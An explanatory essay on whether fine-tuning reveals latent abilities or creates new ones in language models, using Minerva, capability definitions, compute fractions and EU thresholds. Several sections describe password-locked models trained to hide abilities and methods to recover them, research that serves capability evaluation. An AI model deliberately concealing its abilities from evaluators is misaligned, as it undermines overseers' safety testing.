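# When fine-tuning reveals a capability and when it creates one

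## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

Google's language model PaLM solved 8.8% of the problems on a test of competition mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM a little further on mathematical text. The resulting model, Minerva, solved 50.3%, more than the 40% a PhD student had scored on a sample of the same problems. Could PaLM already do the mathematics, or did the extra training give it a new ability?

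The same question comes up whenever someone improves a language model by fine-tuning, the general name for such extra training. Training that brings out an ability the model already had is called elicitation, and training that gives it a new one is called creation. It is sometimes easy to tell which has happened, but not with Minerva. Its headline score of 50.3% also needs careful reading because it comes from majority voting, in which the model answers each problem 64 times and only the most common answer counts. With one answer per problem, Minerva scores 33.6%, which is lower than the student's score.

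### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its output is a score for every token that could come next. Software around the function turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again, so the answer grows one token at a time. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so running the same problem 64 times can produce many different answers.

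A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing nodes. The largest version of PaLM has about 540 billion weights.

Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text, comparing its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusting the weights to give that token a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In base 2, the penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and ten bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After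 an exam question, it may write the solution, or it may write four more questions, since exam papers often list one question after another.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a base model's weights, on anything from a few examples to billions of tokens. The term covers methods that have little in common. Supervised fine-tuning uses inputs paired with the outputs developers want. Instruction tuning does this with many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with its answer, so that the model gets better at following instructions in general. In distillation, a stronger model writes the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples.

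Continued pretraining again trains the model to predict the next token, but on a large body of text from one field. Lewkowycz and colleagues did this with mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so it needs no worked answers to copy. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

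Developers also choose how many of the numbers to train. They can add small components called adapters to a model and train only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, from the paper *LoRA* (2021). For a fixed weight matrix W₀, training learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, and the model runs on W₀ + BA. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction needs only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The 8 is the rank, which developers can raise to train more numbers. At the highest rank, the method can express roughly what ordinary fine-tuning can. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) puts the typical reduction in trained numbers at several orders of magnitude.

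"A small amount of fine-tuning" can mean few examples, little computation or few trained parameters. One of these can be small while another is large. For example, a developer can train a small adapter on billions of tokens.

### Elicitation and creation

Elicitation provisionally means getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, sampling many answers or light fine-tuning. Creation means giving a model an ability it lacked. A latent capability is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They describe elicitation as surfacing structure that was present but hard to access, and teaching, their term for creation, as encoding predictive structure that the model did not have.

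Two people speaking English can sound the same even if one also speaks Spanish and the other has never studied it. The bilingual person will switch to Spanish if you ask, though your request contains almost no information about the language. The other person needs a few years of lessons, which have to contain a great deal of it. Models pose a similar problem, as Donoway and colleagues point out, because a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training, and in both cases the score can rise as the training data grows. PaLM's 8.8% is compatible with either a latent capability or an absent one.

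Some cases fall between these two. A third person grew up with Spanish but has not used it for thirty years. A fourth speaks Portuguese and will be reading Spanish newspapers within weeks of starting lessons. The teacher gave the fourth person some of their Spanish, but most of what they needed was in place before the first lesson. Much fine-tuning may be more like this than like either of the clear cases.

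Researchers can build clear cases of both elicitation and creation in models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) used models that had been fine-tuned to show some of their abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The models already had these abilities, so recovering them without the password is clearly elicitation. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover them fully. A clear case of creation would be fine-tuning a model to answer questions about private records written after its pretraining ended. The model could not have known those facts before it was fine-tuned on the records.

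Some people use "elicitation" more loosely. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers work meant to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, with techniques that range from better prompts to giving the model a Python interpreter or having several copies of it criticise one another. Unlocking an ability fits the definition above, but enhancing one may not. A model with a Python interpreter will get sums right that it gets wrong alone, and whether to count those sums as the model's own ability is partly a matter of choice.

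### Human baselines and crossing times

A human baseline is the score of a stated person or group on the same test, and it depends heavily on who they are. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, the set of 12,500 high-school competition problems that PaLM and Minerva were tested on. It also reported the scores of six university students, who had one hour to solve 20 problems drawn at random and had to calculate by hand. The 40% baseline is the score of just one of them, a computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics and got 8 right. A student with no strong feelings about mathematics got 13, and two who like it got 14 and 15. The last two, a repeat competitor in the USA Mathematical Olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the international one, each got 18.

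"Human level" on MATH could therefore mean anything from 40% to 90%. Twenty problems is also a small sample. A standard 95% interval around 8 out of 20 runs from about 22% to about 61%, which includes both of Minerva's scores, 33.6% and 50.3%. PaLM was clearly worse than this student, but it is much less certain that Minerva was better. Hendrycks and colleagues offered only a rough comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

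The human range on a task runs from a low human baseline to a high one, and someone has to choose both. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, notes that human performance on most tasks goes down to zero because some people cannot do the task at all. A beginner or an ordinary adult is a more useful lower baseline, and the upper baseline is usually the best human performer. Crossing time is how long AI takes to go from the lower baseline to the upper one on a single task, and a shorter crossing time means a higher crossing speed.

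Chess is the simplest example. Players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a beginner has a rating of about 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program of that strength to 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2, rated 2902, passed the highest human rating of the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. Programs therefore took about 49 years to cross the human range, or 40 if the endpoint is the computer Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov in 1997. The 1957 date comes from a diagram whose source AI Impacts could not find.

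People care about these numbers because they help us estimate how much warning the world will get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. If so, AI might reach Einstein's level very soon after reaching the village idiot's. But AI Impacts collected cases, mostly in board games, where machines took decades to cross the range of human ability.

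### What depends on the answer

A chess program from 1957 was built to play chess, and its games showed what it could do, so the question of latent grandmaster ability doesn't arise. A fine-tuned language model has two relevant dates, the date of the base model and the date of the fine-tuning. Suppose a hypothetical base model from 2020 scores below a low human baseline, a fine-tuned version passes that baseline in 2023, and a different model passes a high human baseline in 2024. These scores are compatible with two timelines. If the fine-tuning created the ability, AI crossed the human range in one year. If the fine-tuning revealed it, the ability dates from 2020 and the crossing took four years, or fewer if a model from before 2024 also had the higher ability in latent form.

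If fine-tuning only revealed an ability, the new score measures something the base model could already do. But if it created the ability, the score measures the effect of the new training and is weak evidence about what the base model could do.

Forecasts also depend on whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates one. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in MATH scores and found that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40%. They concluded that real progress would require new algorithms, not just larger models. Minerva passed 40% the next year, with majority voting, at about 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. One explanation is that large models had more mathematical ability than their scores showed, so the trend in scores didn't track their ability. Another is that the trend was sound for the training those models had received, and Minerva's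 training data supplied what was missing. Which explanation is right affects how anyone should extend a similar trend today. This matters more than it used to because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from what developers do after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use.

The distinction matters even more in safety testing. When a developer tests a model for a dangerous skill and finds nothing, the skill may still be latent, in which case Donoway and colleagues argue that people with little data and money may be able to bring it out. If the skill is absent, anyone who wants it has to supply the missing information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. The AI Security Institute says it studies elicitation mainly because of the risk of underestimating models. It cites research in which elicitation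 techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

How could anyone tell which has happened? Five criteria are candidates:

- The compute fraction, which is the compute spent on fine-tuning divided by the compute spent on pretraining.
- Data novelty, or how far the fine-tuning data contains facts or methods that were absent from the pretraining data.
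- The amount of information, in bits, that training moves from the data into the weights.
- Generalization, meaning whether the gain carries over to tasks that the fine-tuning data did not include.
- Reachability by sampling, meaning whether the base model already produces correct answers now and then if someone draws enough of them.

These five criteria can conflict. For example, a fine-tune could use a small fraction of the original compute and consist entirely of new facts. All five also assume that a model can have an ability without showing it, and it is not obvious what that means for a mathematical function. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", but they must then explain what it would mean for a machine to try.

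## What it means to have an ability without showing it

### What "trying" means for a machine

On Harding and Sharadin's account, which doesn't require a model to have a mind, a model is trying to do something when that aim best explains what it writes. They test this by making small changes to the prompt. Suppose a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, it will still answer 57 when the numbers change, which shows that it gave the correct sum without trying to add.

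Under the full definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds across a range of questions whenever it tries. It only has to do so under some set of background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the rule for picking tokens. The weights don't count as background conditions because they are part of the model. Success must be reliable to rule out luck, since a program that picks every token at random will very occasionally write a correct proof. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's abilities only if the chance of a correct answer reaches a fixed minimum.

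This idea rests on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what someone can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A base model may fail the same test because it doesn't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this distinction along with Harding and Sharadin's definition.

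A low score can mean that a model rarely tries or that it rarely succeeds when it does. Leaving lucky answers aside, the score is the share of problems the model tries, multiplied by the share of those it gets right. A model that tries 10% of problems and gets 88% of those right scores 8.8%, which was PaLM's score on MATH. A model that tries every problem and gets 8.8% right has the same score. Fine-tuning that only made a model try every time would raise the first model's score to 88% and leave the second's unchanged. Harding and Sharadin think that training models on people's preferences mostly makes them less likely to attempt harmful tasks, and that they would do those tasks as well as before if they did attempt them.

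The account has a known problem. If preference training worked perfectly, no prompt would get the model to try to write hate speech. Most people would then say the model can't write it, even though the account might still count it as able because it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin borrow a fix from the philosophy of action and require that the model be reasonably likely to do something that amounts to success. A network with random weights raises a similar worry, because it never tries and so can't fail in an attempt. Here they advise caution about any claim about a model that tries on only a few questions.

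### Being able and being able to learn

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished a person who has never studied grammar from a grammarian who isn't currently using that knowledge. The untaught person is a potential knower only because human beings can learn. The grammarian already has the knowledge and can use it at will, unless something external interferes. Instruction changes the untaught person, but Aristotle thought it absurd to say that using existing knowledge alters the grammarian, just as it would be absurd to say that building a house alters the builder.

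Elicitation looks like the grammarian going back to work, and creation looks like teaching someone grammar. The analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning always alters the model, even when it restores an ability that was certainly there. The obstacle to using that ability can be in the weights.

The philosopher Barbara Vetter has a modern version of the distinction. In her view, a thing can have a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality, which she calls an iterated potentiality (Koslicki 2022, *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*). For example, someone who has not learned the violin can become able to play it. Liquid water can't break, but it can freeze, and then it can break. *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality* (Pickup 2016) distinguishes the immediate manifestation of such a potentiality from the ultimate one. For the violin, the immediate manifestation is becoming able to play, and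 the ultimate one is playing.

A base model that needs fine-tuning before it can do mathematics has at least an iterated potentiality for mathematics, meaning that it could gain the ability through some number of steps. This tells us very little, because there is no limit on the number of steps. Sand also has an iterated potentiality for mathematics, since people can make chips out of it and run a model on them.

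### The triviality argument

Latent capabilities face the same difficulty:

1. A model has a latent capability if some training would bring that capability out.
2. Enough training brings out almost any capability in almost any model.
3. Therefore, almost every model has almost every capability in latent form.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is hard to deny that enough training can do almost anything. Training turned a network with random weights into PaLM and then into Minerva. If "some training" has no limit, the random network already had a latent ability to solve half of MATH. The word "almost" allows for networks that are too small to hold an ability, but a network of PaLM's size is large enough. Distinguishing fine-tuning from training does not avoid the conclusion either. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new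 one that starts from the old one's weights.

One response is to leave training out of the definition. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it shows that capability under some reasonable prompt. They then have to say which prompts are reasonable, because a prompt can give the model an ability it lacked. In their example of translating single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary effectively supplies the ability. Without some such restriction, the triviality argument works for prompts nearly as well as it does for training.

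We can avoid this problem by limiting the amount of training. Let c(M, X) be the smallest amount of training that can make model M do X reliably. Then M has X latently at limit b if c(M, X) ≤ b. The triviality argument now shows only that c(M, X) is usually finite, which doesn't undermine the definition. "PaLM had a latent ability to do competition mathematics" is incomplete, like "Lyon is nearby", and can't be judged true or false until b is specified.

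On this view, latency comes in degrees, as Vetter holds that potentialities do. People can also compare models without agreeing on a cutoff. If one model needs ten examples to learn a task and another needs ten million of the same kind, the first is closer to having the ability.

Experiments only give an upper limit on how much training is needed to bring out an ability, since a better training method might always need less. The amount can also be measured in compute, examples or bits of information, and these measures may give different results.

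### A textbook, a lookup table and a lock

Suppose a novice who knows no French studies a textbook for a month and can then translate simple letters. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the novice lacked the ability at the start, because they would have failed if they had tried. The ability was latent given a budget of one month and one textbook, but not given a budget of one encouraging sentence. Most people would say the study created the ability, because the French came from the book. But a cat would learn no French from a month with the same textbook, so the novice also contributed a great deal.

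Fine-tuning a model on every question and answer in a mathematics test until it has memorised them all would raise its score to 100%. If someone then changed the numbers in the questions, the model would give the old answers and fail. Harding and Sharadin would say that it still can't do the mathematics, so training has neither revealed nor created a mathematical ability. In a similar real case, research they cite shows that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects, which makes its score on that dataset poor evidence of causal reasoning.

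The lookup table also shows why a budget has to limit how much the training data reveals about the test's answers, as well as the amount of compute. Memorising a short test may take very little computation, so a generous compute budget alone would let almost any score on it count as latent.

A model that had memorised the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would pass any test of two-digit addition scored only on its answers. Harding and Sharadin accept that memorising every possible case can amount to an ability. A lookup table for ten-digit numbers would need about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ entries, far more than any model could store, so a model that reliably adds such numbers must be using another method.

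The remaining case is a password-locked model whose password is long and random. The model still has the ability, because the password is only a background condition. Guessing the password could be far harder than writing a textbook, but the model learns no mathematics from it. The difficulty of finding the right help is therefore separate from how much the model learns from that help.

### Models locked on purpose

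Greenblatt and colleagues started with a strong model for each task, usually trained further on that task, and a much weaker one. To make a locked model, they trained the strong base model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak model's answers otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

The main tasks were writing code, solving MATH problems, explaining flaws in code, and answering MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the tasks that call for long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer provides so little information. With four options, it carries at most two bits.

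Demonstrations from one area of MATH also restored performance in the others, and training on one kind of task could unlock another, even when the two had different passwords. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from the weak model, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers can hardly have taught the locked models to do better than the weak model, so the improvement must have come mostly from abilities the locked models already had.

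Elicitation also failed in several cases, even though the ability was certainly there:

- On explaining faulty code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never reached the level that the password unlocked. The strong model had learned this task by reinforcement learning and had become better at it than the reference explanations could make it. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own answers closed the gap.
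- Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, took the locked models above Llama's own level but left them short of their full ability, however many demonstrations they got.
- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on code but did badly on MATH when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. It almost never produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

A failed attempt at elicitation is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, particularly when the demonstrations are poor.

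In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* tested a more robust way of hiding abilities, adapted from a technique called circuit-breaking. Prompting could still recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, could not. When the ability to write code was hidden this way, only fine-tuning restored it. How hard an ability is to recover therefore depends on both the ability and how it was hidden.

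### How natural hidden abilities differ

Some natural failures resemble password locks. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that certain models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. But they know of only a few such cases, and they list several ways in which their models may be unrepresentative. A locked model can simply check for the password, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. The strong behaviour may also be unusually easy to restore, because the researchers had trained the model on exactly that task. And since the weak model had learned by imitating the strong one, its answers gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point, which might be missing in a natural case.

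Fine-tuning might hide an ability only superficially, so they also trained small networks from scratch with the lock in place. These networks had 18 million parameters and learned to apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks that had acquired the lock through fine-tuning. This was still a small amount of data, but the task was a toy one.

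A locked model has the whole ability in working order and shows it when given one known prompt. A base model that does badly at mathematics might instead have many of the pieces without ever having put them together. Greenblatt and colleagues make no claim about such cases. They also exclude very large fine-tuning runs that teach new capabilities, citing Minerva as an example. They assume, without testing it, that Minerva's training created a capability.

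The experiments show that when a model already has a full ability, a few good examples usually bring it out. To conclude the reverse, that a model had the full ability because a few examples were enough, one also needs to know how many examples a model without the ability would have needed.

### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues ran that comparison on small models in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in artificial strings, nearly always a's and only rarely b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

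Several kinds of evidence suggest that the fine-tuned model roughly counted the a's and added one. A linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity, could still read off the number of a's after fine-tuning. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper. If f is the old ability to count a's and g is the wrapper that adds one, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

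They then trained the model to count a's again. The old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had also included plenty of b's, and in about 3,000 when b's had been rare. A comparison model that had only ever learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps, which is not many more than 3,000. It also needed a higher learning rate, which means larger changes to the weights at each step.

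A second experiment used models that write simple children's stories. The researchers took models that could write plot twists, used six variants of fine-tuning to make them stop, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same training to a model whose pretraining data contained no stories with twists. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier judged whether each story had a twist.

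| Training steps | Stories with a twist, six models that had lost the habit | Stories with a twist, control model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12–69% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–88% | 31% |
| 300 | 50–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–94% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps the control has caught up, and its score no longer indicates that it started without the ability. This illustrates the triviality argument, since enough training brought out twists in both kinds of model. The two kinds can be told apart only with a small training budget, such as 30 steps. Even then the separation isn't clean, because the slowest of the six models was at 44% and the control was already at 31%.

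Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that old abilities survive fine-tuning than for the claim that higher scores after fine-tuning come from old abilities. They studied only fine-tuning with learning rates well below those of pretraining, and they sometimes found larger internal changes at the higher end of that range. A long run of continued pretraining could behave differently.

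### Is it the same mechanism inside?

These experiments suggest a criterion based on a model's computation rather than its scores. Fine-tuning reveals an ability if the base model already contained the computation behind the correct answers, and creates one if training had to build that computation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a matching conception of capability, under which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even an inactive one. It also describes a behavioural alternative, under which a model has a capability over a stated set of inputs if it reliably gives the right outputs on them.

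*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B can judge its own uncertainty. Before any training for this task, the model's stated confidence matched the uncertainty in its answers better than chance, and fine-tuning improved the match. Training it only to choose between answering and delegating also made its stated confidence more accurate, although the training data contained no confidence ratings. Intervening on the relevant internal activity changed the stated confidence but left the accuracy of the answers mostly intact. These results suggest that fine-tuning connected the model's reports to a signal it already had.

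Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe their models as acquiring capability beyond the pretrained state, which looks like the opposite result. They fine-tuned six models that match images to text, and tested whether the models could match a picture to a list of attributes that didn't name the thing shown. With the best training method, the median score on a standard image collection rose from 29.9% to 44.6%, and some gains carried over to other collections.

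However, they define acquisition as a score above the base model's, and revealing a latent ability would also raise the score. One of their results suggests elicitation. Training a model on bird names alone temporarily raised its score from about 13.9% to at least 15.6% on matching descriptions to birds from a separate collection. Since the training text contained no descriptions, the model probably drew on associations it already had.

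The mechanism criterion gives a clear answer for a locked model, where the old computation is intact behind a switch. It also works for the lookup table, because the stored answers are new and the base model had no circuit for producing them. The textbook case is harder, because a novice who learns French from a textbook adds thousands of words but uses the same memory and grasp of grammar as before. A fine-tuned model likewise reuses most of what it has, whatever it learns, so some reuse isn't enough to call the result elicitation.

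In the wrapper formula g(f(x)), f is the existing computation and g is what training adds, so whether training revealed or created the capability depends on how much g contributes. Adding one to a count is trivial. But if f recalls a theorem and g works out when to apply it, g may be most of what people mean by mathematical ability. Someone has to measure the size of g and choose how large it can be before the result counts as creation. The mechanism criterion therefore needs a budget too, but one that limits how much training adds to the network rather than the resources that training uses.

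It is also hard to apply. Jain and colleagues could look for the number of a's because they had designed the task and so knew what the model needed to compute. They used several methods because each can mislead on its own. A probe, for example, may find information that the model never uses. To settle the Minerva case this way, researchers would have to identify the computations behind Minerva's correct solutions and look for each one in PaLM.

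## How much compute the extra training used

Comparing the circuits inside PaLM and Minerva would be very hard, but comparing the compute that went into them takes only a little arithmetic. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual estimate for a standard language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies the same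 formula for estimating their own training compute.

To get the compute fraction, divide 6ND for the fine-tuning run by 6ND for pretraining. If developers fine-tune all of a model's weights, N is the same in both runs and cancels out along with the 6. What remains is a ratio of tokens:

compute fraction = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens.

Pretraining a hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 600 million tokens adds 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 0.03% of the pretraining compute.

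Suppose two teams each fine-tune a copy of this model on 600 million tokens. The first team's test accepts only single-letter answers, but the model keeps writing paragraphs, so the team trains its copy on questions the model already gets right in its own words, with the answers cut down to letters. The second team trains its copy on several thousand books in a language the model has never seen. Both copies go from failing their tests to passing them, and both runs have a compute fraction of 0.03%. But the first run is elicitation, while the second is mostly creation, even if the model's knowledge of other languages made the new one easier to learn.

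### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of tokens gives the ratio of compute only for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Training a small adapter takes roughly 4ND operations instead of 6ND, because the computer doesn't calculate changes to the original weights. This reduces compute by only about a third, even when the number of trained parameters falls several hundredfold. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts adds about 2N operations per token, including tokens in attempts that developers discard.

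The total also depends on which computation is counted. For the most powerful models, the European Commission includes discarded attempts, so if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But it excludes the compute used to train a teacher model whose answers a smaller model learns from.

The cost fraction also differs from the compute fraction. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so a run with a compute fraction of 10% would have a cost fraction of about 20%.

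### The argument from low compute

Some people take a low compute fraction as evidence of elicitation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining used.
2. So little compute can't build a substantial ability.
3. Therefore, the base model already had the ability.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) comes close to this view. According to the paper, it is generally accepted that fine-tuning mostly "modulates" general capabilities and does not significantly increase them. The paper compares three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, with their base models, and in every case fine-tuning used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining. For Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, the figure was about 0.2%. But the paper also acknowledges that fine-tuning can have a large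 effect on narrow tasks. Comparisons with a human baseline usually concern such tasks.

The first premise is often true, but it depends on how much text the model was pretrained on. If the invented model had been pretrained on 20 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the fraction for the same language course would be 0.003%, though the model might learn just as much from the books.

The second premise is the weaker one. Pretraining covers a huge number of subjects, most of them with a very small share of the text. If 0.03% of the invented model's pretraining text was in Welsh, then the model learned its Welsh from 600 million tokens, exactly the size of the fine-tuning run. That small share doesn't show that the model already knew Welsh before it saw those tokens. They were probably enough only because the other 99.97% taught the model so much about language in general, and fine-tuning probably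 depends on earlier training in the same way. So a low fraction is decent evidence that most of what the ability needs was already in place, but not that the ability itself was.

Sometimes fine-tuning also has very little to add. Suppose a country raises its sales tax from 20% to 22% after a model's pretraining ends. The model gets every bill wrong until fine-tuning on a few dozen corrected bills fixes the error. The compute fraction is almost zero, but the score rises from zero to nearly perfect. The model could already multiply, but its pretraining data didn't include the new rate.

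A small amount of training can also pass on the results of a much larger training run. When a small model learns from a stronger model's explanations, most of the compute behind those explanations went into training the stronger model, and the small model's compute fraction doesn't include it.

A high fraction also doesn't show that training created a capability. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, and its developer uses reinforcement learning to raise that to 95%. If the model has to write many long attempts during training, the run could use half as much compute as pretraining did, yet it may only have made an existing behaviour reliable. In the extreme case, a developer could train a model on its own typical output for as long as pretraining lasted and teach it almost nothing.

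The argument does work for very small runs. A single demonstration restored most of a password-locked model's coding performance. One worked solution contains too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. This inference depends on how much the demonstration contained, and dividing its length by the number of pretraining tokens adds nothing to it.

### Turning gains into compute

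Compute can also measure the size of an improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining and estimated how much more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement as each technique. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

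Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they looked for published cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger model without it. For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters improved more on some mathematics tests from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, than from growing to 540 billion parameters. Both sizes had trained on the same number of tokens, so the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times (540/62) as much training compute. Many of their estimates are lower bounds, and they say they don't have high confidence in any single one.

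| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5–50 times as much |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
| Toolformer (trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
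| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (trained on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other tests, none on many | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance by at least as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Such a large gain from so little compute may mean that the ability was latent, or just that the fine-tuning data was well suited to teaching it. Davidson and colleagues assume that the extra pretraining would use the same general mix of text as before, which is a very inefficient way to learn a narrow skill. For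 example, a model might need an enormous amount of general text to pick up a rare language that it could learn from a few thousand well-chosen books.

The prompting rows are better evidence of latent ability because prompting changes no weights, so any gain must come from what the model already had or from what the prompt itself teaches. Toolformer is less clear, since some of its gain comes from the calculator and the search engine. InstructGPT looks largely like elicitation. It got far better at following instructions but did not improve on many other tests, as one would expect if training had mainly changed how the model responds to requests.

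The measure also can't be applied to tasks that a bare model can't do at all, such as carrying out a chemical synthesis with laboratory equipment. No amount of extra pretraining would let the bare model operate the equipment, so there is no C′ to compare with. Davidson and colleagues give no estimate for such cases.

These numbers are for models from 2020 to 2023. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with results from more recent models, they found smaller gains. Developers now routinely train many models to reason step by step, so a gain measured against a model that doesn't reason this way is little help in predicting what the next technique will add.

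### One third, in European law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, this means about 667 billion tokens of fine-tuning, over 1,100 times as many as in the invented example.

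A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed number instead. The number is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

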